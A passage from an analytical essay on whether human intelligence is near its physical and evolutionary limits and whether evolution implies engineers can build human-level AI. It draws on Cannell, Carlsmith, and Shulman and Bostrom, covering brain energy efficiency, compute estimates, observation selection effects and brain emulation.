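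But this evidence does not show that selection favoured intelligence itself. Researchers measured the variants' effects in modern industrial societies, and Akbari and colleagues say it is unclear how those effects relate to what was useful in the past. A variant that is now associated with longer schooling might have spread because it protected people from disease. Comparisons between siblings have also shown that genetic scores for cognitive performance partly reflect families' social position.

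In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) questions whether general intelligence has much evolutionary value. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years without it, while *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and has already developed several technologies that could cause its own extinction. Klotz also argues that intelligence did not help species survive mass extinctions. When an asteroid wiped out most dinosaurs, the animals that survived tended to be small, to have flexible diets, or to live in burrows or water. He cites evidence that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction today because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters.

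The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it sets one young species against a whole group of related ones. Vertebrates are a fairer match, and they have lasted even longer. Klotz also picks simple animals that survived, although many others, such as the trilobites, died out. A more basic problem with using his argument here is that he measures how long a species lasts, whereas natural selection works mainly through differences between individuals in the same population. A trait can spread because it helps its carriers and still make the species more likely to die out. Klotz accepts this distinction and cites a finding that birds with larger brains are less likely to die in a given period.

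Doubts about whether selection favoured intelligence, if anything, strengthen conclusion B. If selection for intelligence was weak, or acted mostly on something else, there is less reason to expect the human brain to be near the best possible. Even strong selection would only have brought it closer to the best brain that a hunter-gatherer could feed and give birth to.

### How much room this leaves

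Natural selection increased reproduction, and it had to work with limited energy and inherited parts. It could have made the human brain the best possible thinking device only by coincidence. This is very unlikely, so some improvement is probably possible, but we can't infer from these reasons how large it could be. Many tiny improvements may be missing because of genetic drift, but we don't know how many, and a local optimum may be slightly or much worse than a better design.

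Even if we know how much resources have changed, we can't tell how much intelligence would change. Suppose abundant food allowed brains to double in size. Brain volume varies among people with a standard deviation of roughly 10 per cent, and its correlation with IQ is about 0.24, so one standard deviation of volume goes with 0.24 × 15, or 3.6, IQ points. Doubling would be an increase of ten standard deviations, or 36 IQ points if the relationship were causal and stayed the same at larger sizes. Nobody has a brain close to that size, so we have no measurements from which to determine whether the gain would be 36 points, five or none.

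## How the brain's hardware compares with a machine's

Cells could not have made silicon chips, but this supports conclusion B only if chips give a thinking machine something that neurons can't. Chips have large advantages over neurons, but most would make a machine faster or bigger rather than directly better at reasoning. Many of the brain figures below come from Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay on the forum LessWrong that argues the brain gets about as much computing out of its energy as any practical device could.

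| Property | Human brain | Machine | Mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest signalling rate | About 1,000 spikes a second | About a billion clock cycles a second | Speed |
| Signal speed | Up to 100 metres a second | Half the speed of light in wires, two thirds in optical fibre | Speed and scale |
| Size | About a litre | Up to a large building or several | Scale |
| Power | 10 to 20 watts | Over 1,000 megawatts at the largest site | Scale |
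| Memory | About 10^15 bits | As much as the owner buys | Scale |
| Reliability | Noisy components | Almost no errors | Quality, in long chains of steps |
| Copying | Impossible | Routine | Scale |
| Inspecting and editing | Very limited | Routine | How quickly builders can improve it |

### Speed

A spike is the electrical pulse that a neuron sends down its axon, a long fibre that leads to other neurons. In the fastest axons, a spike travels 10 centimetres in a millisecond. A signal in a wire travels the same distance in less than a nanosecond, which is over a million times faster.

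Speed can also affect the quality of thought, because some methods need many steps in sequence. Each step from one group of neurons to the next takes about 10 milliseconds, so a way of analysing images that needed 1,000 steps would take a brain ten seconds, which is too slow for an animal watching for predators. A reader's comment under *Brain Efficiency* gives a similar example from programming. A programmer who must find the sine of a number in two clock cycles needs an enormous table of stored answers, but one with 200 cycles can calculate it with almost no memory. Fast hardware therefore allows methods that could not have evolved in brains, though nobody knows whether any of them would improve general reasoning.

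Cannell doubts that a millionfold advantage in clock rate would make thought a million times faster. By his estimate, a graphics processing unit (GPU, the chip that runs most AI) could in 2021 do enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the speed of a brain, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. A thousand GPUs would have enough memory, but at every step they would have to move all the network's stored values from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic, which takes time and energy. It is more efficient to fetch each value once and use it for a thousand copies of the network. The GPUs would then run a thousand minds at about human speed rather than one mind a thousand times faster.

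Chips that store values where they do the arithmetic, as brains do, would avoid much of this traffic. Cannell expects heat to limit them instead. A device that used 10 watts at the brain's speed would use 10 megawatts at a million times that speed, and a brain-sized device could not get rid of that much heat.

### Why a larger brain costs more

If a brain doubled in length, width and height, it would have room for eight times as many neurons, but signals would take twice as long to cross it. Thicker axons could make up for the delay, because in axons with an insulating sheath, the speed of a spike is roughly proportional to the axon's diameter. But an axon twice as long and twice as thick takes up eight times the volume, so eight times as many of them would take up 64 times as much space as the original axons, in a brain with only eight times the volume.

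Large brains must therefore either accept longer delays or have fewer long connections, which means that signals between distant regions pass through more neurons. Longer axons also use more energy per signal. Thinner axons would save space, but Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* suggests that human axons may already be close to the smallest size that physics allows. In a much thinner axon, a few membrane channels opening at random could set off a spike without any incoming signal.

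Distance delays signals in machines too, but their signals are so much faster that the delay becomes a problem only at much larger sizes. Light travels 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. A machine whose parts exchanged signals a thousand times a second could therefore be spread across 200 kilometres and have no more delay than a brain has across 10 centimetres. If the parts exchanged signals a billion times a second, a signal in a wire would travel only 15 centimetres between exchanges, and the machine would have to be about as compact as a head. Engineers can choose a size and exchange rate between these extremes.

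### Memory, errors and copies

A synapse is a connection between two neurons, and learning changes how strongly it passes on a signal. Cannell puts the number of synapses at about 2 × 10^14 and the information in each at about 5 bits, which gives 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes. A few hard disks can hold that much, although reading them takes hours. People can't add synapses at will, but they can write things down. A machine's main advantage here is therefore that it can search stored information faster, and knowing more doesn't guarantee better reasoning.

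The brain's components make many more errors than a chip's. A commenter under Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023), who said he worked on AI chips, thought this might explain some human failings. If a synapse has only 16 distinguishable levels of strength, he suggested, people may overlook small differences, such as risks of less than a few per cent. Cannell replied that AI developers had moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and then 8-bit, and would probably end up near 4-bit, which also gives 16 levels. Networks can work with such imprecise parts because random errors partly cancel, so the average of 100 equally noisy synapses has a tenth of the error of one.

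Errors do more damage in a long chain of reasoning. If each of 1,000 steps has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and one mistake ruins the result, only about one attempt in 23,000 succeeds. People get through long calculations by writing down each step and checking it. Digital hardware almost never makes this kind of error, but an AI model running on it can still reason badly, because the chip accurately carries out whatever method the model uses, even a poor one.

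Copying makes a bigger difference. A network link that carries 100 gigabits a second could copy all 10^15 bits in less than three hours, and the copy would have everything the original had learned, whereas educating another person takes about twenty years. Engineers can also read every value in an artificial network and run it again on the same input with one value changed to see the effect. Neuroscientists cannot yet reliably measure how a single neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal goes about its life. Engineers may not understand the values they read, but they can try a change on a copy and discard it if the result is worse.

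### How much computation would match a brain

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) estimates how much computing power would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can. The estimate is in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Carlsmith wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and consulted more than 30 experts.

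He compares the project to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. A builder could work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel, and that number would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, an estimate based on the brain can show that some amount of computing would probably be enough, but not that a machine needs that much.

Carlsmith puts most weight on a method that counts signals between neurons. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses. He thinks a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses each second. A simple model needs about one operation to represent the effect of each signal, and he allows up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Modelling what determines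 whether each neuron fires gives the same range, assuming 100 to a million operations a second per neuron. He suspects that modelling learning would also fit within this range, and that the brain's other kinds of signalling, which are mostly slower or less precise, would add little.

A second method estimates how much computation a machine needs to do the work of one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain. For example, a vision program called EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 operations to classify an image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes about 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle estimate, Carlsmith assumes that fully human performance would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that recognising images uses between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the brain's capacity. These assumptions, which he calls "very made-up", put the whole brain's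 capacity between 10^15 and 10^16 FLOP/s.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, using Hans Moravec's estimate for detecting edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, using neural networks that predict its output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex, using image classifiers | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Communication between neurons, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

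Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and that there is less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He warns that the science is far from settled. One attempt to imitate a single neuron needed such a large artificial network that, if every neuron were as complicated, the whole brain might take 10^21 FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so it may be unnecessary to model every one. Cannell later called Carlsmith's range needlessly wide. He counts about 2 × 10^14 synapses, each active about once every two seconds and doing the equivalent of one to ten operations each time, giving a total of 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second.

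Hardware has since covered nearly all of this range. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI hardware, projects that Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, will have the computing power of 1.824 million H100s when it is finished. Its peak speed would be about 1.8 × 10^21 operations a second, which exceeds even the amount that Carlsmith thought was very unlikely to be necessary. If he is right, engineers no longer lack the raw processing speed to run an AGI. His figures don't cover the computing needed to train one or the memory and communication needed to run it, and engineers would still have to work out how to write the software.

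### The energy of one operation

Erasing information always produces some heat. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is

$$E_{\min}=kT\ln 2=(1.38\times10^{-23})\times 310\times 0.693\approx 3\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules}$$

A 20-watt brain doing 10^15 operations a second would use 2 × 10^-14 joules per operation, nearly seven million times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

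The ratio is very rough. A commenter under *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* pointed out that Carlsmith estimates what it would take to model the brain, not how much computation the brain performs. With 10^17 operations a second instead of 10^15, the ratio would be about 67,000. One operation can also erase several bits. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers and then discarding them erases up to 16 bits, which would reduce the ratio from seven million to about 400,000.

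Cannell thinks Landauer's minimum is the wrong standard because it applies only to switches that are uselessly slow or wrong half the time. He puts the energy for a reliable switch at about one electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules), roughly 50 times the minimum. He also argues that a synapse does much more than flip a switch, because it multiplies an incoming signal by its strength and represents the result by the number of charged particles that flow.

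The number of particles varies at random, as the number of photons in a dim flash does. If the average is N particles, the typical variation is √N. Telling 256 levels apart, which is 8-bit precision, requires the variation to be no more than about 1/256 of the total, so N has to be at least about 256², or 65,536. Cannell's fuller calculation gives about 100,000. At a tenth of an electronvolt each, 100,000 particles use 10,000 electronvolts, or 1.6 × 10^-15 joules, which is about a twelfth of what the brain uses for an operation.

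Wiring would account for much of the rest. Cannell estimates that a conventional wire uses at least a tenth of an electronvolt to carry a bit one nanometre, so carrying it a millimetre takes at least 100,000 electronvolts, or 1.6 × 10^-14 joules. He concludes that the brain is probably within about a factor of ten of the best possible energy efficiency for a device of its size.

### Objections to Cannell's limit

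*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 reply by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, points out that physics does not require any of these uses of energy. A digital device could in principle multiply two 8-bit numbers using about a third of an electronvolt. A machine can recover most of the energy that represents a bit when it erases the bit. Moving information requires no minimum amount of energy, since a hard disk drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

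Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which lose this energy as heat, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. Reversible computers, which would recover the energy, are possible in theory, but he says hardly anyone is working on them and that they would be bulky, slow or sensitive to noise. The two agree that the brain is far from the limits set by physics but disagree about how much of the gap engineers could ever close.

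Others doubt that the brain is near even a practical limit. A commenter on the prize announcement noted that about 10,000 molecules carry one spike across a synapse and the cell then has to pump them back, while thousands of ions also flow in and out of the axon. He could not see how this process could be within a factor of a thousand of the best possible. Cannell replied that a synapse needs many particles because it also stores a value, adjusts it and amplifies the signal. His answer depends heavily on how precise the stored value is. Measurements he cites suggest an average of about 5 bits, or 32 levels, in one brain region. That would require only about 1,000 particles, a sixty-fourth as many as 256 levels. He argues that a minority of very precise synapses account for most of the energy use.

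A reader of *Brain Efficiency* also challenged Cannell's minimum energy for wires by comparing it with an ordinary network cable, which carries 10 gigabits a second in each direction over 100 metres and uses 2 to 5 watts at each end. This comes to between 2 and 5 × 10^-15 joules per bit per millimetre, three to eight times below Cannell's minimum. The example shows that his minimum doesn't hold for all wires, but it doesn't show that the brain could have done better, because the cable is far too thick for a chip or a skull. The researcher Steven Byrnes disputed the same figure at length in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023).

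Two physicists whom Carlsmith interviewed were also sceptical. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expects the machinery that sends a bit along an axon to be very far from the theoretical limit, though he thinks some other biological processes, such as building proteins, are very efficient. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel reasons that a nerve needs redundancy because it is a large system with many moving parts. Cannell may still be right that brains are hard to beat on 10 or 20 watts with conventional parts, and today's AI chips don't beat them. Epoch AI expects the finished Colossus 2 to use 1,531 megawatts for its 1.824 million H100-equivalents, or about 840 watts each. At 10^15 operations a second, this is 8.4 × 10^-13 joules per operation, about 40 times the brain's figure and 280 million times Landauer's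 minimum. The actual energy per useful operation is higher, because chips rarely run at their peak rate.

### Efficiency and capability

A machine can be much less efficient than a brain and still be more capable. One comment on Cannell's essay compares this to birds and aircraft. Birds fly long distances on very few calories, but anyone who wants to get from New York to London quickly takes a plane, because jet fuel is cheap enough that the waste doesn't matter.

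Byrnes remarked that a machine as capable as a person could use 1,000 times the power of a brain and still cost less to run than his local minimum wage. Such a machine would use 20 kilowatts, which costs two dollars an hour at ten US cents per kilowatt-hour. This excludes the chips, which would cost more than the electricity, but it shows that a machine's lower energy efficiency is not much of an obstacle to AGI.

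A machine can also draw far more power than a brain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimated in November that a site in New Carlisle, built by Amazon for Anthropic, could supply 1,037 megawatts to its computers, as much as 52 million brains use. Colossus 2 came second with 946 megawatts, enough for 47 million brains. These are estimates of capacity, and a site may use less. If computers need 840 watts for every 10^15 operations a second, which is Carlsmith's central estimate of one brain's computation, New Carlisle can do as much arithmetic as about 1.2 million brains. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

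None of this makes the data centre as intelligent as a million people, or even one person, because using power doesn't by itself produce thought. Its intelligence depends on whether anyone has software that turns the extra computation into better reasoning, which we can't tell from hardware figures. But the figures do remove one reason for doubting conclusion B. A machine can use more than 20 watts, even if Cannell is right that no practical machine can get more thought out of 20 watts than a brain does.

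Cannell accepts this. He calculates that, with the right software, about 1,000 GPUs could run a brain-sized model as about 1,000 agents, each using a kilowatt or less, and that the world could power billions of these agents. His argument about efficiency is mostly about how fast hardware can improve after machines reach the human level. If chips are already approaching the same limits as the brain, engineers will have less room for rapid gains after that point and will have to build more machines instead of much better ones.

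### Learning from limited data

Humans still appear to learn more than machines do from a given amount of experience. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, trained on roughly 100 billion words. Cannell compares this with the 10 billion words that a person who never slept would encounter in 64 years at five words a second. At that rate, a person exposed to four hours of language a day would encounter about 500 million words by age 20, a two-hundredth of GPT-3's total, and would reason much better than GPT-3 did. Cannell estimated, from how language models improved with size, that a model would need between 1,000 and 10,000 times as many words as a person to match human performance.

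However, people learn from more than words. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10^15 bits through the senses over a lifetime, a thousand times more than the roughly 10^12 bits in GPT-3's training text. A child who hears the word "cup" has usually seen, held and dropped one. But most of this sensory data has little to do with law or algebra, and children born blind learn to talk without visual data, so sensory experience probably doesn't explain the whole difference. People also start with a brain that evolution has already adapted to the world, whereas a language model starts with random values.

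The gap is smaller in vision. By 2021, image classifiers could match trained people on a standard test of 1,000 categories after seeing about 100 labelled examples of each. A person would need about 40 hours to view the same pictures once. The classifiers went through them several times, but people come to the task with years of visual experience.

Games give a cleaner comparison, because people and programs play by the same rules. Cannell estimates that a professional Go player has the experience of about 40,000 games, and says that DeepMind's AlphaZero reached champion level after about as many. His arithmetic seems wrong. He equates those games with 4 million board positions, but he gets that number from 100,000 rounds of training on 4,000 positions each, which is 400 million. At the same number of positions per game, AlphaZero would have needed about 4 million games, a hundred times a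 professional's experience. This is close to the 5 million that Carlsmith gives for its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero.

Some programs use extra computation to make up for limited experience. EfficientZero learned to play Atari games at a human level from two hours of play by simulating a huge number of moves between the real ones. This works well where a program can predict the effects of its moves. It is harder in medicine or politics, where the program would learn errors from its own wrong predictions.

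More recently, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, described brains as learning and adapting over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems use. They compared energy rather than data, but the two are connected because a system that needs more examples uses more energy to process them. GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' test points to a related weakness, since a person can remember a correction from one day to the next.

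Copying offsets much of this disadvantage where data are plentiful. A model that needs a thousand lifetimes of text has to learn from it only once, because every copy then has the same knowledge, whereas each medical student has to start from the beginning. Copying helps much less with a new disease that has affected only thirty patients, because it doesn't add any cases to learn from.

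## Whether evolved intelligence shows that engineers can build it

Natural selection produced human intelligence without a plan, which suggests that engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. Chalmers argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence mechanically, without miracles, and that if evolution could do that, people can probably do it too, before long. He claims only a prima facie case, because evolution may have needed enormous luck or a history too complicated to copy.

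Moravec defended the second premise by arguing that evolution and engineers both search among possible designs, and that both can reach a complex design only by working in stages. Suppose a device has 30 parts, each of which could take ten forms. Trying every combination would take 10^30 trials. Perfecting six groups of five parts separately would take 100,000 trials per group, or 600,000 in total, plus some work to fit the groups together. Moravec concluded that if something evolved, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task".

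He also used the comparison with flight to explain why AI research was going slowly. Early aircraft failed mainly because their engines were too weak for their weight, and he thought computers in the 1970s were too weak in the same way. Given enough power, engineers could get crude designs working and refine them afterwards.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* tests this comparison with an imaginary debate from before the first aeroplane. A sceptic argues that evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds, so engineers might have to breed flying machines by crashing one generation after another. The sceptic's opponent expects aeroplanes at about the time engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, and the historical data support this prediction. But flight is a single case whose outcome is already known. Bacteria have copied themselves from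 simple nutrients for more than three billion years, and nobody has yet built a machine that does this, so an example in nature doesn't tell engineers how long they will need.

### What the argument assumes

Shulman and Bostrom reconstruct the evolutionary argument in two ways. The argument from problem difficulty has four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce.
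3. If it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

"Not hard" means that small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, so that most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence. In the other scenario, evolution needs so much luck that only one in 10^1000 planets with life develops it.

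Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth. The third relies on confidence in engineers, which must be based on evidence other than evolution. But too much confidence would make the argument pointless, because someone who thinks engineers can solve even the problems that were extremely hard for evolution doesn't need to appeal to evolution.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the first two premises but relies less on engineers' ingenuity. A genetic algorithm makes random changes to a population of candidate programs, keeps the best ones and repeats the process. The argument adds the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to do as much searching this way as evolution did. Both versions therefore depend on the second premise, that intelligence was not hard to evolve.

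### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Shulman and Bostrom think Moravec and Chalmers overlooked an observation selection effect. Anyone who asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve lives on a planet where it did. Suppose a trillion planets have life. If intelligence evolves on half of them, 500 billion planets have observers. If the chance is one in a trillion, probably about one does. In both cases, all the observers find that intelligence evolved on their own planet.

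The evolution of flight is much better evidence than the evolution of human-level intelligence, because people could have existed on a planet without birds but not on one where human-level intelligence had never evolved. Nautilus' *You Don't Need a Big Brain to Fly* (2025) lists three separate origins of flight among vertebrates, in pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence has evolved only once that we know of. Moravec's comparison treats the two as equally good evidence.

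Philosophers disagree about how to correct for the selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two leading approaches with a coin toss. God creates ten people if a fair coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and puts each in a separate numbered room. One of them, who knows the setup, finds that she is in room 7.

According to the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were randomly sampled from all the observers in her reference class, which here is everyone God created. Everyone is in rooms 1 to 10 if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred is if it landed tails, so she should think heads 100 times as likely as tails.

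Under the self-indication assumption, her existence is also evidence that there are many observers. Before she looks at the room number, she should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because it creates 100 times as many people. Seeing the room number then shifts the odds back towards heads by the same factor, so she ends up at fifty-fifty.

If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, self-sampling makes our existence equally likely whether intelligence was hard or easy to evolve, so our existence is not evidence for either. Self-indication overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence was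 not hard to evolve.

Self-indication is difficult to trust because it settles a question in biology with so little biological evidence. It also has the strange result that anyone who gives even a tiny chance to the existence of infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. And it makes it much more likely that we live in a computer simulation, since simulated people could greatly outnumber unsimulated ones. Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will find these results objectionable, and they turn to evidence that still counts under self-sampling alone.

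### What other animals add

Self-sampling lets us learn from abilities that evolved outside our own ancestry. Suppose echolocation, the ability to navigate by echoes, evolves either on every planet like ours or on only 1 per cent of them, and we start out thinking the two are equally likely. Human existence doesn't require bats to have echolocation, so finding it on Earth makes the first possibility 100 times as likely as the second.

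Shulman and Bostrom apply this to convergent evolution, the independent appearance of similar traits in different lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nonetheless developed large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Moravec describes a film of an octopus that repeatedly examines a corked fishbowl with a lobster inside, goes back to its den, and finally returns to pull out the cork. The ancestors of crows and humans separated about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

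Given these animals, evolving learning and tool use from primitive nervous systems probably didn't require extraordinary luck. But the luck could have come earlier, in something they all inherited. For example, eyes evolved in many lineages, yet they all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. The evolution of neurons could have required similar luck.

Octopuses and crows also provide little evidence about the step from their abilities to ours. Their brains may work in ways that don't extend to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to most other tasks. Only humans took this step, but that is weak evidence that it was hard, because the first species with technology may prevent others from following by taking over their habitats or driving them to extinction.

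### What the timing adds

Human intelligence appeared late in Earth's habitable life. The planet is about 4.5 billion years old, and the ageing Sun will make it uninhabitable in roughly another billion years. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that this timing suggests intelligence is very unlikely to evolve on a planet like Earth. As far as we know, the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence is unrelated to the lifetime of a star, so it could be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, most civilisations would appear early, unlike ours. If it were far longer, intelligence would rarely evolve before a planet became uninhabitable, and the few civilisations that did appear would tend to appear late, as ours did.

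The same kind of reasoning also limits how many lucky steps evolution needed. A hard step is a change so unlikely that its expected waiting time is longer than the planet's habitable life. If evolution has to complete n hard steps in order, its chance of finishing within a time t is roughly proportional to t^n. Among planets that succeed within their habitable life T, the share that have finished by time t is

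$$\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{n}$$

If Earth took 4.4 billion years out of a possible 5.5 billion, t/T is 0.8.

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80 per cent |
| 3 | 51 per cent |
| 7 | 21 per cent |
| 20 | 1 per cent |
| 100 | 1 in 5 billion |

Earth's history is therefore compatible with a few hard steps but not with hundreds. It is also unlikely that two of them happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If there were seven hard steps and the last happened in that period, the chance that another did too is less than 1 per cent.

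However, the timing of the steps is only weak evidence of how hard each one was. Robin Hanson compares the steps to locks that someone has to pick by trial and error within an hour. The few people who succeed spend about a quarter of an hour on each lock, whether it would take 100 hours or a million years on average. So a single extremely unlikely step between apes and humans would be consistent with Earth's record.

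Some scientists doubt that there were any hard steps. Daniel Mills and colleagues argued in *Science Advances* in 2025 that complex life may have evolved about as soon as changes in the environment, such as rising oxygen, allowed it. In that case, the late arrival of humans is weak evidence that their evolution depended on luck.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect does not defeat the evolutionary argument. The self-indication assumption strongly supports the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve, and the self-sampling assumption gives it mixed or moderate support. Their conclusion seems fair for the early history of brains, where several lineages provide evidence. We have only one case of the last step to human-level intelligence, and the selection effect makes that case the hardest to interpret.

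### The cost of repeating evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also depends on having enough computing power, and Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate how much would be needed. They counted only the evolution of nervous systems, because a computer has an external power supply and doesn't need to evolve a metabolism. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had 100,000 neurons, a deliberately high figure, they would have 10^24 neurons in total, and other animals might bring that to 10^25.

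Simulating a neuron takes from about one operation a second in a very crude model to around ten billion in a very detailed one. Repeating a billion years of evolution in one year would also require the simulation to run a billion times faster than real time. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 operations a second. The upper figure matches their inputs (10^25 neurons × 10^9 for the speed-up × 10^10 operations a second per neuron), but the same multiplication gives 10^34 for the lower one, a thousand times their figure.

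A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so their range totals between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate for training an AI model was Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4. Even the low end of the range is 600 billion times as much. At its projected peak speed, the finished Colossus 2 data centre would need about 5.5 billion years to reach that low end, which is longer than Earth has existed.

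Starting the simulation later in evolution would require less computation. Before farming, there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons between them. Simulating that many neurons for six million years, at 1,000 operations per second per neuron, would take about 2 × 10^35 operations. That is still 400 million times the estimate for training Grok 4, and engineers would first have to build an ape's brain as the starting point.

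Shulman and Bostrom expect that engineers could search much more efficiently than evolution did. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and much of natural selection acts on contests between parasites and immune systems. Engineers could also test candidate minds on short abstract problems instead of simulating whole lives. Nobody knows how much computation this would save, and Shulman and Bostrom mention 10^5, 10^10 and 10^25 as possible factors. A factor of 10^12 would bring the low end of the range within reach of a training run like Grok 4's, but the high end would need a factor of 10^25.

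If intelligence was hard to evolve, even these figures are far too low, because engineers would have to simulate evolution on a vast number of planets before intelligence evolved on one of them.

### Learning from people instead

AI developers have not tried to repeat evolution's search. They train today's models mainly by gradient descent, which measures the error in a model's output, calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect that error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it. In a model with a billion parameters, testing the changes one at a time would take a billion extra runs. Calculus gives all billion answers with about as much computation as a few runs. Natural selection gets much less information from each trial, because an animal's number of surviving offspring depends on all its genes at once and on a great deal of luck.

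Language models also learn from text that people wrote, including centuries of explanations and arguments. Evolution produced intelligence without examples of intelligent behaviour to copy, so the models' success doesn't show that engineers could do the same.

This makes little difference to conclusion A, since educated adults also learned most of what they know from other people. It could matter more for conclusion B, because human writing contains no examples of reasoning better than the best people's.

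Engineers also made this progress without following evolution's designs closely. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2023) calls himself "a machine that thinks" and takes people's existence as proof that such machines are possible. He also argues that working out the brain's evolved programs first would be extremely useful to anyone who wants to build human-like intelligence. Developers of language models mostly skipped this work, but their models are far from human-like in some respects, such as memory. Tooby may therefore still be right about building something that thinks as people do.

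Progress in AI is in one way better evidence than evolution about how hard intelligence is to build. People would exist whether or not language models worked, so the selection effect does not distort the evidence from these models. In 2010, Chalmers thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms and said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. The models' later successes are a reason to think that the problem is easier than it looked then, regardless of how often intelligence evolves.

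### Copying a brain

Brain emulation would make the most direct use of the human example. Chalmers's argument for it has three premises: the brain is a machine, people will be able to emulate it, and an emulation would be AI. He bases the first on biology, which treats every other organ as a system of parts that follow physical laws. He bases the second on the claim that computers can simulate physical processes to any desired accuracy. The third follows from his definition of emulation, which requires an emulation to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour.

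The argument that engineers could build intelligence by copying the human brain does not depend on how likely the brain was to evolve, because billions of brains now exist to copy. Engineers also would not need a theory of intelligence if they could measure the parts of a brain and simulate how each one works.

Engineers are a long way from simulating a human brain. Biologists mapped the wiring of the 302 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but by 2025 nobody had a simulation that reproduced everything the worm does. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used that map to build a simple simulation, which correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming.

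In 2025, the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, producing about 1.6 petabytes of data. A human brain is roughly a million times that size, so mapping one in similar detail would produce well over a million petabytes. Later that year, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated an entire mouse cortex of nearly ten million neurons on the supercomputer Fugaku. They filled in much of the wiring from statistics instead of copying one particular mouse, and the simulation did not behave like a mouse.

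A wiring diagram leaves out much of what an emulation would need. It shows which neurons connect, but usually not how strongly each connection works in the living animal or how learning changes it. These gaps seem to matter, since researchers have had a complete diagram for the worm *C. elegans* for forty years and it has not been enough to emulate the animal.

The evidence is better for replacing small parts of the nervous system. A cochlear implant does the work of damaged cells in the inner ear by turning sound into electrical pulses and sending them to the auditory nerve. Many users can follow speech. This supports the premise that the substrate does not matter, but only for a fairly simple job at the edge of the nervous system.

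### Objections to the substrate premise

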